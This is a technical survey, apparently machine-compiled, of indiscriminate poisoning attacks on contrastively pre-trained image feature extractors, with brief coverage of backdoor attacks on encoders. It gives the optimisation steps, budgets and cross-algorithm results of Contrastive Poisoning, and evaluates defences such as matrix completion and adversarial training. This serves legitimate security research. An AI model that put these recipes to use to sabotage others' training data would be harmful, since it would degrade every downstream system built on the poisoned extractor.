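# Indiscriminate data poisoning of pre-trained feature extractors and the loss of downstream performance

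## How a frozen feature extractor is used and where poisoned data can enter

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of a machine-learning model's training data. Indiscriminate poisoning, also called an availability attack, aims to increase the model's errors on ordinary test inputs, regardless of which inputs it gets wrong. Early research studied models that one party trains from start to finish on a single labelled dataset. Many systems are now built in two steps. First, one organisation trains a large network on a large dataset. Other people then reuse that network, unchanged, as the first stage of their own classifiers. The reused network, called a feature extractor or encoder, turns an input such as an image into a list of numbers called features. Corrupted data can enter at either step, and the step determines how many tasks are affected and what the attacker needs.

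### From an image to a prediction

Take a photograph of a retina that a clinic wants to label as diseased or healthy. Before the clinic does anything, a provider has pre-trained an extractor f on other images, the upstream data, which may include no retinas at all. The clinic freezes f, which means that it keeps the network's weights fixed. It passes its own labelled photographs through f, stores the features, and trains only a linear head on them, a single layer that turns features into class scores. In *FOCUS* (2026), a benchmark of vision models on retinal images, the computation for an image $x_i$ runs as follows:

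$$z_i = f(x_i), \qquad \ell_i = w^{\top} z_i + b, \qquad s_i = \sigma(\ell_i)$$

Here $z_i$ is the list of features, $w$ holds one trained weight per feature, $b$ is a trained constant, and $\sigma$ converts the total into a score between 0 and 1 for the positive class. With more than two classes, the head has a set of weights for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. In *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning*, He, Zha and Katabi (2022) write the whole classifier as $h = g \circ f$, which applies the extractor $f$ and then the head $g$.

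The head has few trainable parameters. ResNet-50, a common image network, produces 2,048 features, so a ten-class head on top of it has 20,490. In *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026), each image goes through the frozen encoder once, and training on the stored features then takes 0.1 seconds on average per dataset. Pre-training takes far longer. In *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, He, Fan and colleagues (2019) needed about six days on 64 graphics processors to pre-train a ResNet-50 on roughly a billion Instagram images. It makes sense to do this once and share the resulting network. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) pre-trained a network with seven billion parameters without labels, froze it, and obtained state-of-the-art results in object detection and image segmentation. One pass of an image through such a network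 can supply the features for several tasks.

The head depends on the extractor because it can use only the information in $z$. If the extractor gives two classes the same features, no choice of head weights can separate them, however many clean labels the clinic has.

### How contrastive learning produces features

Much of the research on poisoned extractors concerns contrastive learning, a way of pre-training without labels. *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple version, SimCLR. SimCLR takes a batch of images and makes two altered views of each by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring. The extractor turns each view into features, and a small network called the projection head turns them into a shorter vector. Training adjusts both networks so that two views of the same image (a positive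 pair) get similar vectors and views of different images (negative pairs) get dissimilar ones. After training, engineers discard the projection head and keep the extractor f.

The usual loss, the quantity that training drives down, is InfoNCE. For a view with vector $q$, its partner $k_+$ and K negatives, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_q = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{(q^{\top} k_j \,-\, q^{\top} k_+)/\tau}\Big)$$

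The sum runs over the negatives $k_1$ to $k_K$, and a term is large when that negative is more similar to $q$ than the partner is. The dot product, $q^{\top} k$, measures similarity, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss separates near vectors from far ones. The loss is the ordinary classification loss for picking the partner of $q$ out of K + 1 candidates. An extractor that gave every image the same vector would have a loss of log(K + 1), because all the candidates would be equally similar to $q$. With SimCLR's default batch of 4,096 images, each view has 8,190 negatives, so that loss would be about 9.0.

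Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, proved what minimising this loss amounts to when the number of negatives M grows without limit. After subtraction of log M, the loss tends to

$$-\frac{1}{\tau}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[f(x)^{\top} f(y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\log \mathbb{E}_{x^-}\big[e^{f(x^-)^{\top} f(x)/\tau}\big]\Big]$$

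In this formula, f(x) is a vector of length 1, so all features lie on a sphere. The inputs x and y are two views of one image, and $x^-$ is an independent draw from the data. The left-hand term measures alignment and is smallest exactly when both views of every image map to the same point. The right-hand term measures uniformity and is smallest when the features spread evenly over the sphere, provided some extractor can achieve this. On a finite dataset, no extractor can achieve both perfect alignment and perfect uniformity, so training ends in a compromise between them.

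This geometry helps explain why a linear head can be enough. If the images of one class cluster in a cap on the sphere, a plane can separate that cap from the rest, and a linear head defines such a plane. But neither term of the loss contains a class label, so the loss doesn't guarantee that images of one class will cluster. Whether they do depends on which common property of the two views the extractor picks up.

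Chen and colleagues found a naturally occurring case of this gap. With only one kind of alteration, SimCLR could match views almost perfectly and still learn poor features. For random cropping, they suspected that colour was the cause, because two crops of one photograph tend to have similar colour histograms, and histograms alone are enough to tell images apart. A pattern like this is a shortcut, meaning that it satisfies the training objective without any learning of the content. Colour distortion removes this shortcut, and raising the strength of the distortion from one-eighth to full increased accuracy on ImageNet, the standard thousand-class benchmark, from 59.6% to 63.2%. The same change lowered the accuracy of a network trained with labels by about a point. An attacker can also plant a shortcut on purpose, which is the principle behind the contrastive poisoning of He, Zha and Katabi.

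Three contrastive algorithms recur in the experiments. SimCLR takes its negatives from the same batch, so it benefits from very large batches. MoCo, from He, Fan and colleagues, compares each view with a long queue of vectors that a second copy of the network produced from recent batches. BYOL, which Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, trains one network to predict the output of a second copy for the other view of the same image, and uses no negatives.

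In MoCo and BYOL the second copy is a momentum encoder, a network whose weights trail behind those of the main one. After each training step its weights $\theta_k$ move slightly towards the main network's weights $\theta_q$:

$$\theta_k \leftarrow m\,\theta_k + (1-m)\,\theta_q$$

With MoCo's default of m = 0.999, the copy moves a thousandth of the distance to the main network per step. BYOL is puzzling because its loss looks like alignment with no uniformity term, so a constant output would minimize it. *Run Away From your Teacher* (2020) starts from this puzzle. Grill and colleagues never saw BYOL collapse to a constant output in their experiments. They hypothesize that the slow-moving copy, together with an extra prediction layer on the main network, prevents it.

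### What an attacker may want

Poisoners have one of three aims. A targeted attack makes the model misclassify specific inputs chosen by the attacker. A backdoor attack makes it misclassify any input that contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. An indiscriminate attack lowers accuracy on test inputs in general. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) classes targeted and backdoor attacks as attacks on a model's integrity, and indiscriminate attacks as attacks on its availability.

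The distinction matters because the best-known poisoning attacks on extractors target integrity and leave general accuracy nearly unchanged. In *PoisonedEncoder*, Liu, Jia and Gong (2022) carried out a targeted attack on upstream data. They joined the image they wanted misclassified to images from the wrong class, and added 500 of these composites to the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. Random cropping can then produce one view from each half of a composite, and contrastive training gives the two views similar features. When the downstream task was STL-10, another ten-class image set, the attack succeeded in eight of ten trials. Accuracy on other STL-10 images went from 71.8% to 71.5%.

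Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, similarly exploited cropping to install backdoors. Their attack, CorruptEncoder, pastes an object from the target class and a small square trigger into separate parts of a background image. They added 650 such images, which made up 0.5% of the upstream data. A downstream classifier for 100 ImageNet classes then assigned 89.9% of test images with the trigger to the target class. Its accuracy on images without the trigger was 61.2%, compared with 60.8% for a classifier using a clean extractor.

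These backdoor attacks are designed to preserve accuracy, which Zhang and colleagues list as a "utility goal". This helps the attacker because a user who tests the extractor on clean data sees nothing wrong. Both groups explain the intact accuracy in much the same way. The poisoned images are still natural images, so the extractor learns ordinary features from them along with the planted association. A successful backdoor is therefore not evidence that the same small amount of poisoned data could degrade an extractor's overall performance. An indiscriminate attacker has to spoil the features of most images, while the extractor is still learning useful features from the remaining clean data.

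### Two places to put the poison

Upstream poison enters the extractor's training data and can harm every task built on that extractor. Liu and colleagues point out that providers often gather images with a web crawler, so an attacker can publish poisoned images where the crawler will find them. A collection of a billion images is too large to inspect by hand.

How much an upstream attacker must know depends heavily on the aim. PoisonedEncoder required some images of the target class, but no knowledge of the clean upstream dataset, the network's architecture or the loss. The backdoor paper *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment* (2025) likewise assumes a small collection of reference images and gives 0.5% of the upstream data as a typical limit on the poison. He, Zha and Katabi, who want to lower overall accuracy, give their attacker far more control. By default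 the attacker alters every image in the upstream dataset, but cannot change the labels or the victim's choice of architecture, initial weights or training routine. They consider both an attacker who knows which contrastive algorithm the victim will run and one who does not. An attacker without inside knowledge can craft the poison on a surrogate (a stand-in model) and rely on it to affect the victim's model too. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) describes this tactic for poisoning in general.

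Downstream poison enters the labelled data for one task, while the extractor is unpoisoned. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) studies this case, using h for the head alone. Its attacker knows the training data, the extractor and its weights, and the training procedure, and can add examples to the training set. The weights are easy to obtain when the extractor is public, as the DINOv3 models are. Tampering with the labelled data may be harder. Liu and colleagues note that downstream datasets are often small enough to clean by hand, and may be proprietary data from a trustworthy source.

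A poisoned head harms only its own task because the extractor beneath it is unchanged. The owner can recover by cleaning the data and retraining the head, a layer that trains in seconds. A poisoned extractor can harm every task that uses it, and someone who discovers the poison has to repair the extractor, pre-train it again or find another.

### Two budgets, and the same noise as protection

Researchers limit the attacker in two ways. One limit is the poisoning fraction, the number of poisoned examples added divided by the number of clean ones, which Lu and colleagues write as $\epsilon_d = |\nu|/|\mu|$. With 50,000 clean images, $\epsilon_d$ = 0.03 allows 1,500 poisoned ones. A value of 1 means half of the combined dataset is poisoned.

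The other limit is the perturbation bound, the largest change allowed to any pixel. It is usually 8/255, meaning that each colour value may move by at most eight steps on the 0 to 255 scale used in digital images, so that people do not notice. An attack can face either limit or both. Unlearnable examples are datasets in which every example carries a small perturbation meant to stop models from learning its real content. No clean examples remain, so Lu and colleagues set $\epsilon_d = \infty$. The default upstream attack of He, Zha and Katabi also alters every image, by up to 8/255. The two limits cannot be converted into each other. A few hundred grossly distorted images and 50,000 faintly altered ones require different kinds of access, and an accuracy figure means little unless both limits are reported.

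A dataset's publisher can alter every image in it, which few outsiders could do. Researchers therefore also study the same perturbations as a way to protect data. The survey *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (2026) treats unlearnable examples as a way to restrict unauthorised training on released data. The images remain useful to people, but a classifier trained on them should do badly on clean test images. As an example of unauthorised training, He, Zha and Katabi cite a company that built a face-recognition model from billions of photographs without anyone's consent.

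The same method can be used to protect data or to sabotage training. *Dual-branch Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2026) proposes a technique for protecting data and warns that others could use it to degrade legitimate training or disrupt public datasets. *When Priors Backfire* (2026) acknowledges a similar risk. The drop in accuracy that an attacker wants to cause is also what a data owner wants as protection. However, a person who perturbs only their own photographs controls a very small part of a web crawl, so experiments that perturb the whole dataset do not show what effect that person would have.

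### Measuring the harm

The standard test is to retrain on the poisoned data, measure accuracy on clean test data, and report the drop from the accuracy of an unpoisoned system. To test upstream poison, He, Zha and Katabi pre-train an extractor $f_p$ on the poisoned dataset, freeze it, train a linear head $g_p$ on a labelled dataset, and test $g_p \circ f_p$. If the head's training data are clean, any loss of accuracy comes from the extractor. To test downstream poison, Lu and colleagues keep the extractor $f$ fixed and retrain only the head on the mixture of clean and poisoned examples.

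A linear probe trains a linear head on a frozen extractor and measures its test accuracy. A same-dataset probe uses the pre-training dataset, now with its labels. Lu and colleagues call this "fine-tuning", although the extractor stays frozen. A transfer probe uses a different dataset. It is more informative about how far upstream damage spreads, because it shows whether the damage also affects tasks the attacker didn't tamper with.

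Probe scores need careful interpretation. On a balanced ten-class task, guessing gives 10%, so features whose score falls from 90% to 45% still carry a good deal of information. A linear probe also measures only what a linear head can use, and a larger head might recover more. Small differences are the least reliable. *FOCUS* uses one probe configuration for all models and cautions that other settings could change comparisons with small margins. In the PoisonedEncoder experiments, which were not meant to change general accuracy, accuracy on the satellite-image set EuroSAT rose from 81.6% to as much as 85.5% after poisoning. A drop of one or two points in a single run is therefore weak evidence of an indiscriminate attack.

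## Poisoning the images from which a contrastive extractor learns

Contrastive Poisoning is an upstream attack. The attacker adds faint noise to the images on which a provider pre-trains an extractor, and does not change the labelled data that later trains the head. He, Zha and Katabi presented it at ICLR 2023 as the first indiscriminate attack to work against contrastive learning. Their SimCLR extractor, pre-trained on poisoned CIFAR-10, scored 44.9% in a same-dataset probe, compared with 91.8% for a clean one. This much damage required poisoning every image. When they poisoned only a fifth of the images, the extractor was about as good as one pre-trained without those images.

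### Why poisons for supervised training mostly fail

Earlier indiscriminate attacks on deep networks targeted supervised training, in which the network learns directly from labelled images, and two of them serve as comparisons. In the original method for making unlearnable examples, an attacker trains a classifier and repeatedly adjusts the noise to lower the classifier's loss. The noise becomes a marker for the class, and a network that later trains on these images can use the marker and ignore the picture. Adversarial poisoning, the method of *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021), starts from a trained classifier. The attacker alters each image until that classifier assigns it to a wrong class. The altered image contains features that help to recognise the wrong class, so a network that trains on it with its original label learns false associations. In experiments by He and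 colleagues on CIFAR-10, supervised networks reached test accuracies of 19.9% when trained on unlearnable examples and 8.7% when trained on adversarial poisons, compared with 10% for guessing.

Contrastive pre-training on the same images gave much higher accuracy. With a head trained on clean data, SimCLR reached 91.3% after pre-training on unlearnable examples and 81.5% after adversarial poisoning. MoCo reached 90.9% and 80.3%, and BYOL 91.6% and 78.6%. He et al.'s explanation is that supervised poisons tend to cluster by class, and a class marker does little to lower the loss in contrastive pre-training, which uses no class labels.

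Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024), in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, ran SimCLR on 16 kinds of poisoned CIFAR-10. Thirteen of the poisons came from methods without contrastive training, and ten of those left accuracy between 86.1% and 90.6%, compared with 91.3% for clean data. But adversarial poisoning lowered accuracy to 48.4%, far below the 81.5% that He and colleagues had measured.

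He and colleagues trained the head on clean labelled images, so the poison entered only upstream. Wang and colleagues assumed that the victim has only poisoned images, so their main experiments also trained the head on poisoned data. When they trained the head on clean images instead, adversarial poisoning lost much of its effect, while Contrastive Poisoning lost little. They conclude that after supervised poisoning the extractor still produces useful features for clean images, but a head trained on poisoned features doesn't learn to use them. The relevant figure for upstream damage alone is therefore 81.5%.

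Labels may not be the whole explanation. Contrastive pre-training also augments its images far more strongly than supervised training does, and noise tuned only to mild augmentation may not survive. When Wang and colleagues generated error-minimising noise under increasingly strong augmentation, SimCLR's accuracy fell from 83.5% to 52.4%, even though the noise was still built around class labels. The head accounts for part of that fall because it was trained on poisoned data. But the extractor's features for clean and poisoned images also moved further apart, which suggests that the extractor was damaged as well.

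Recent evidence has also weakened the idea that supervised poisons work as simple class markers. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) reports a rank correlation of only 0.03 between the damage a poison does and how easily a linear classifier can sort its noise by class. Adversarial poisoning, for example, was effective even though its noise was hard to sort. The paper also describes a newer poison that lowered SimCLR's accuracy more than two earlier ones did, but that comparison did not include Contrastive Poisoning.

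### Making the noise

Ideally, the attacker would find the noise that maximises the test error of the finished system. A direct search would need a complete pre-training run, here 1,000 passes through CIFAR-10, to judge each candidate. He and colleagues solve an easier problem. They look for extractor weights θ and noise δ that together make the contrastive loss as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\min_{\delta:\,\|\delta(x)\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}}\big(f_\theta;\{x_i+\delta(x_i)\}_{i=1}^{B}\big)\Big]$$

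Here $x_i$ is a clean image, $\delta(x_i)$ is its noise, B is the number of images in a batch and ε is the perturbation bound of 8/255. Both minimisations lower the loss, so the attacker is in effect giving the extractor an easy way to reach a low loss without using the content of the images.

The attacker alternates between two kinds of update. With the noise fixed, they train the extractor on the noisy images for $T_\theta$ ordinary gradient steps. Then they fix the extractor and improve the noise over $T_\delta$ batches. For each batch they repeat the following update $T_p$ times, where $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the noise on image i:

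$$\delta(x_i) \leftarrow \Pi_\epsilon\big(\delta(x_i) - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the direction of change for each colour value. The step size η is 0.8/255, and $\Pi_\epsilon$ clips any value that has moved more than 8/255 from the original. Noise that starts at zero can therefore reach the bound in ten steps. After the last round, the attacker releases the noisy images and no longer needs the extractor.

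This version gives every image its own noise. In a second version, all images of a class share one pattern, and the attacker sums the gradients of the images in that class before taking the sign, so only the second version needs labels. On CIFAR-10, the attacker adjusts 30,720 values for ten class patterns, compared with about 154 million for 50,000 separate images.

For per-image noise, He and colleagues ran 600 rounds, each with 100 extractor steps and 100 noise batches, and updated the noise five times per batch, for a total of 300,000 noise updates. For per-class noise, they ran 200 rounds, each with 20 extractor steps and 20 noise batches, and updated the noise once per batch, for a total of 4,000. They alternated more often between training the extractor and updating the noise for per-class noise because many images in each batch contribute to the same pattern. With long rounds, the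 pattern would overfit to the extractor's current weights, but it has to work at every stage of the victim's training.

Making the poison takes about as much computation as pre-training an extractor. He and colleagues needed 8 to 12 hours on four graphics processors to make noise for CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred classes. The victim's pre-training took 8 to 10 hours. The noise took 20 to 30 hours on more powerful processors for ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet with about 127,000 training images. Wang and colleagues needed about 48 hours for CIFAR-10 on a single processor. They and others have since made poisons that take less computation to make and also damage supervised training.

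### Passing gradients through the augmentations and the second encoder

The victim trains only on randomly altered views of the noisy image. These alterations, called augmentations, could remove the noise. For example, converting an image to greyscale replaces each pixel's red, green and blue values with 0.299R + 0.587G + 0.114B, so a pattern that adds to red and subtracts about half as much from green almost disappears.

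The attacker therefore must work out how each change to the original image affects the loss after augmentation. This is possible because the augmentations are all differentiable. A brightness change multiplies each pixel by a factor, so the gradient is multiplied by the same factor. Cropping and flipping move pixels, so each pixel's gradient is sent back to its original position. Resizing makes each new pixel a weighted average of old ones, and the same weights divide the gradient among them. He et al. wrote their own differentiable versions of these operations because the existing library processed images slightly differently from the software that victims normally use. Since the augmentations are redrawn for every batch, the optimisation favours noise that works under many crops and colour changes.

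MoCo and BYOL add a complication. One view goes through the main network and the other through the momentum encoder, whose weights trail behind. In normal training, no gradient flows through the momentum encoder, because gradient steps do not set its weights. But the attacker is adjusting the image, and the image affects the outputs of both networks. If q is the output of the main network and k that of the momentum encoder, the gradient for the noise has two parts:

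$$\nabla_\delta \mathcal{L} = \Big(\frac{\partial q}{\partial \delta}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial q} + \Big(\frac{\partial k}{\partial \delta}\Big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial k}$$

An attacker who reuses the victim's training code gets only the part with q. He et al. include both parts. With per-image noise, MoCo's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 74.8% when they used one part and 55.1% when they used both, and BYOL's was 79.9% and 59.6%. With per-class noise, the additional damage was about ten points in each case.

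### What the poisoned extractor learns

The noise in a poisoned image gives two views of it similar features. He and colleagues trained SimCLR on poisoned CIFAR-10, then measured the cosine distance (0 for vectors that point the same way, 1 for perpendicular ones) between the features of two views of the same image. The distance was close to 0 for poisoned images and as large as 1 for some clean ones. The extractor had learned to match views by their noise, so it often produced dissimilar features for two views of a clean image.

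The geometry of the loss helps explain why learning stops there. The loss pulls a vector $q$ towards its partner $k_+$, but both have length 1, so only the part of the pull that runs along the sphere can move $q$. That part is proportional to

$$k_+ - (q^{\top}k_+)\,q, \qquad \text{with length } \sqrt{1-(q^{\top}k_+)^2}$$

When the similarity $q^{\top}k_+$ is 0.5, the length is 0.87. It falls to 0.14 at a similarity of 0.99, and to zero when the two vectors coincide. Once the noise has brought the two views together, almost no pull remains to teach the extractor to match them by shape or texture.

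He and colleagues attribute the damage mainly to this failure of alignment. Wang and colleagues found that uniformity, the even spread of features over the sphere, worsens too. They compared clean and poisoned images in the same poisoned extractor. The mean squared distance between two views of an image was 0.55 greater for clean images, which corresponds to a cosine similarity about 0.28 lower. The uniformity loss was 0.87 higher for clean images, so different clean images were also closer together. For ordinary unlearnable examples, the two gaps were only 0.05 and 0.03. Across all 16 poisons, SimCLR's accuracy correlated at −0.82 with the alignment gap and −0.88 with the uniformity gap.

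Both changes make it harder for a linear head to separate the classes. Views of the same clean image are scattered in feature space, and different images lie close together, so the classes overlap. This fits the finding that training the head on clean data does not undo the damage from Contrastive Poisoning.

Per-image noise damaged SimCLR more than per-class noise, which left accuracy at 68.0%, and produced a larger gap between the alignment of poisoned and clean images. This may be partly because SimCLR uses negatives. On CIFAR-10, about a tenth of an image's negatives come from its own class, and the extractor cannot use per-class noise to tell them from the image, so it still has to use some content. BYOL has no negatives, and per-class noise was slightly more effective against it, leaving accuracy at 56.9%, compared with 59.6% for per-image noise. These experiments did not test this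 explanation directly.

Random noise of the same size reduced SimCLR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 91.8% to 90.4%, so the damage comes mostly from the structure of the noise and only slightly from lower image quality.

### Damage to clean downstream datasets

He and colleagues also ran transfer probes in which they trained the head on clean data. The extractor was a ResNet-18 (a small image network) pre-trained with SimCLR. All figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

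| Pre-training data | Downstream task | No poison | Per-image noise | Per-class noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 91.8 | 44.9 | 68.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 47.2 | 16.7 | 28.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | 78.2 | 43.1 | 58.4 |
| ImageNet-100 | ImageNet-100 | 69.3 | 48.2 | 55.6 |
| ImageNet-100 | CIFAR-10 | 72.5 | 59.9 | 62.9 |
| ImageNet-100 | STL-10 | 82.0 | 67.8 | 71.6 |

Performance fell on every downstream task, although the attacker had not touched the downstream data. This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that poisoning the pre-training data harms downstream performance through a frozen extractor. Someone training the CIFAR-100 head could have checked every labelled image and still ended up with 16.7%.

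The damage spread much less to other tasks when the extractor was poisoned through ImageNet-100 than through CIFAR-10. Tasks with different numbers of classes can be compared by the share of above-chance accuracy that survived poisoning. The extractor poisoned through CIFAR-10 kept 43% of it on CIFAR-10, 34% on CIFAR-100 and 49% on STL-10. The one poisoned through ImageNet-100 kept 69% on ImageNet-100 and about 80% on both other tasks. The latter's 67.8% accuracy on STL-10 is poor for this extractor but still far above chance.

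ImageNet-100 has more images, larger images and more varied content than CIFAR-10, and the victim trained for 200 passes instead of 1,000. The experiment cannot separate the effects of these differences, so it doesn't prove that larger datasets are harder to poison. Larger images don't always limit the damage either. Wang and colleagues later used a different poison to reduce SimCLR's accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 61.8% to 5.2%, though they also trained the head on poisoned images, and training the head on clean images weakened that poison on CIFAR-10.

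### When the attacker guesses the wrong algorithm

An outsider may not know which algorithm the provider will run. Three groups tested noise made with one algorithm against victims that used another. The third group, Liu, Backes and Zhang (2023), reported its tests in *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks*. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent.

| Noise made with | Tested by | SimCLR victim | MoCo victim | BYOL victim |
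|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | He and colleagues | 44.9 | 82.0 | 85.4 |
| SimCLR | Wang and colleagues | 38.7 | 69.3 | 79.5 |
| SimCLR | Liu, Backes and Zhang | 38.7 | 78.7 | 87.3 |
| MoCo | He and colleagues | 54.9 | 55.1 | 71.1 |
| MoCo | Wang and colleagues | 53.7 | 47.9 | 56.8 |
| MoCo | Liu, Backes and Zhang | 44.9 | 44.8 | 72.8 |
| BYOL | He and colleagues | 65.1 | 64.2 | 59.6 |
| BYOL | Wang and colleagues | 39.3 | 32.7 | 41.8 |
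| BYOL | Liu, Backes and Zhang | 47.2 | 38.4 | 53.8 |

The figures from He and colleagues are for per-image noise and a head trained on clean images. In the other two groups' experiments, the victim had only poisoned images, so the head was trained on them too. Those two groups' figures therefore combine damage to the extractor with damage to the head, although training the head on clean images made little difference to Contrastive Poisoning in the cases Wang and colleagues checked.

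All three groups agree that SimCLR noise works well against SimCLR and poorly against BYOL. Noise made with a momentum encoder transfers better. This affects which noise an attacker should choose, because the noise that does the most damage to SimCLR in the original experiments is nearly useless if the provider runs BYOL.

Per-class noise transferred more evenly between algorithms. When He and colleagues generated the noise with BYOL, SimCLR scored 60.7%, MoCo 61.8% and BYOL 56.9%. They noticed that per-class patterns from all three algorithms look like chessboards, which may be why one pattern works against several algorithms.

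Studies disagree on whether momentum encoders protect the victim. In the original experiments, by He and colleagues, the best attacks lowered accuracy to 44.9% for SimCLR, 55.1% for MoCo and 56.9% for BYOL. They concluded that a momentum encoder makes an extractor more robust, since the noise has to produce agreement across two different networks. But when Liu, Backes and Zhang used noise generated with BYOL, MoCo did worse than SimCLR, and Wang and colleagues found the same. The protection seems to depend on how the attacker makes the noise, so a provider should not rely on it.

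The choice of network mattered less. He and colleagues made the noise with a ResNet-18 and tested it on four other architectures, all pre-trained with SimCLR. Accuracy fell from 92.8% to 49.1% for ResNet-50, from 93.5% to 48.4% for DenseNet-121, from 89.4% to 42.6% for MobileNetV2 and from 88.3% to 35.1% for VGG-19. All five are convolutional networks, which process images with small sliding filters, so these results are weak evidence of how the noise would affect the transformer networks that many newer extractors use.

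A victim who has labels can also train a supervised network instead of using contrastive learning. This works against per-image noise. For supervised training on SimCLR noise, Liu, Backes and Zhang measured 93.8% accuracy, and Wang and colleagues measured 94.5%. Supervised training fails against per-class noise because the noise is also a perfect marker of the class. In the original experiments, supervised accuracy fell to about 10%. The two later groups disagree on BYOL noise, with one measuring 93.7% and the other 11.0%. The low figure would fit per-class noise, but the cause of the discrepancy is not established.

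### How much of the dataset the attacker has to poison

The experiments so far left no clean images upstream, but He and colleagues also poisoned smaller shares of CIFAR-10 and pre-trained SimCLR on the mixture. For comparison, they pre-trained it on the remaining clean images alone, as if the victim had found and discarded every poisoned one. The poisoned images replace clean ones, so a share of 20% means 10,000 poisoned and 40,000 clean images, or a poisoning fraction of 0.25.

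| Share poisoned | Poisoning fraction | Poisoned images discarded | Per-image noise | Per-class noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 89.5 | 89.6 | 89.8 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 89.2 | 88.6 | 89.6 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 87.9 | 88.1 | 89.5 |
| 50% | 1 | 85.2 | 83.7 | 86.4 |
| 80% | 4 | 78.6 | 72.2 | 80.7 |
| 90% | 9 | 70.6 | 59.1 | 76.5 |
| 100% | no clean images | – | 44.9 | 68.0 |

The column for discarded images shows how much of the damage comes from losing clean data and how much from the presence of poisoned images. When 90% of the images are poisoned with per-image noise, accuracy is 32.7 points below the clean 91.8%. The victim has only 5,000 clean images left, which accounts for 21.2 of those points, and the presence of the poisoned images accounts for the other 11.5. At 80%, the loss of clean data accounts for 13.2 points and the presence of poison for 6.4. At 50%, the figures are 6.6 and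 1.5.

When 20% of the images are poisoned, the poison does no measurable harm. Accuracy is 88.1% with the poisoned images and 87.9% without them, so the victim loses only the benefit of 10,000 good images. With enough clean images, most pairs of views lack the noise, so the extractor can't minimize the loss by matching noise and has to learn the images' content.

Per-class noise looks even weaker in this comparison. At every poisoning share with a baseline, the victim did better by keeping the poisoned images than by discarding them, and at 90% the margin was almost six points. The extractor evidently still learned something useful from the noisy images.

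Differences of about a point are weak evidence. Removing 5% of the images appears to lower performance by 2.3 points, from 91.8% to 89.5%, while removing another 15% lowers it by only 1.6. This unevenness suggests that variation between runs or set-ups is as large as the effect of changing a small share of the images.

An attacker who adds images to someone else's collection does less harm than one who alters images already in it. An outsider who uploads poisoned pictures for a web crawler removes no clean images, so any harm must come from the presence of the poison. On CIFAR-10, that harm was about zero with up to a fifth of the dataset poisoned. The natural attacker is therefore the owner of the data, who can poison all of it before release. He et al. give the example of a medical institution that shares X-ray images.

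Later poisons have been even more sensitive to clean data. When Wang and colleagues left just 5% of CIFAR-10 clean, SimCLR's accuracy rose from 39.1% to 76.8% for one of their attacks and from 52.4% to 69.7% for another. Liu, Backes and Zhang saw a similarly sharp recovery with their own poison. However, *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) describes the belief that 20% clean data is enough to cancel an availability attack, and presents an attack designed to survive such mixing, so the CIFAR-10 table may not apply to every poison. This doesn't change the result for Contrastive Poisoning itself, which at 80% poisoned images did only modestly more harm than removing those images would have.

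The damage depends on the perturbation bound as well as on the share of images poisoned. For the poison of Liu, Backes and Zhang, which also minimises a contrastive loss, SimCLR scored 54.5% with a bound of 4/255, 35.4% with 8/255 and 23.3% with 16/255. An attacker can do more damage with more visible noise, but visible noise is easier to find and remove.

### Defences during pre-training

He et al. tested eight settings on fully poisoned CIFAR-10 with SimCLR. All the defences in these experiments act while the provider pre-trains the extractor, so someone who downloads the finished extractor cannot apply them.

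| Defence | Per-image noise | Per-class noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.9 | 68.9 |
| Weak random noise | 54.1 | 90.3 |
| Strong random noise | 73.6 | 73.6 |
| Light blur (3 × 3 pixels) | 47.8 | 87.9 |
| Heavy blur (15 × 15 pixels) | 59.7 | 62.0 |
| Cutout (a blanked-out square) | 47.7 | 75.0 |
| Adversarial training | 79.3 | 82.3 |
| Matrix completion | 85.6 | 88.2 |

The undefended figure for per-class noise is 68.9% here and 68.0% in their other experiments, a difference too small to matter.

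Matrix completion, which they proposed, worked best. For each training image, the victim deletes a quarter of the pixels at random and estimates them from the rest. To do this, the victim treats the image as a grid of numbers, uses a singular value decomposition to write the grid as a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength, and drops the weaker half. Natural images consist largely of a few strong patterns, so they survive this fairly well. Fine noise depends on many weak patterns and on exact pixel values, so much of it is lost.

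In adversarial training, the victim searches at each step for small changes to the images that would most disturb the features, and trains the extractor to give stable features in spite of them. A clean image lies within 8/255 of its poisoned version, so an extractor that is stable over such distances should give both similar features. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy when there is no attack. In the experiments of Liu, Backes and Zhang, a version of contrastive adversarial training reached 81.2% on clean CIFAR-10, compared with 91.2% for ordinary SimCLR. If the version used by He and colleagues has a similar ceiling, then at 79.3% it removed nearly all the effect of the poison, and most of the remaining gap comes from the defence itself.

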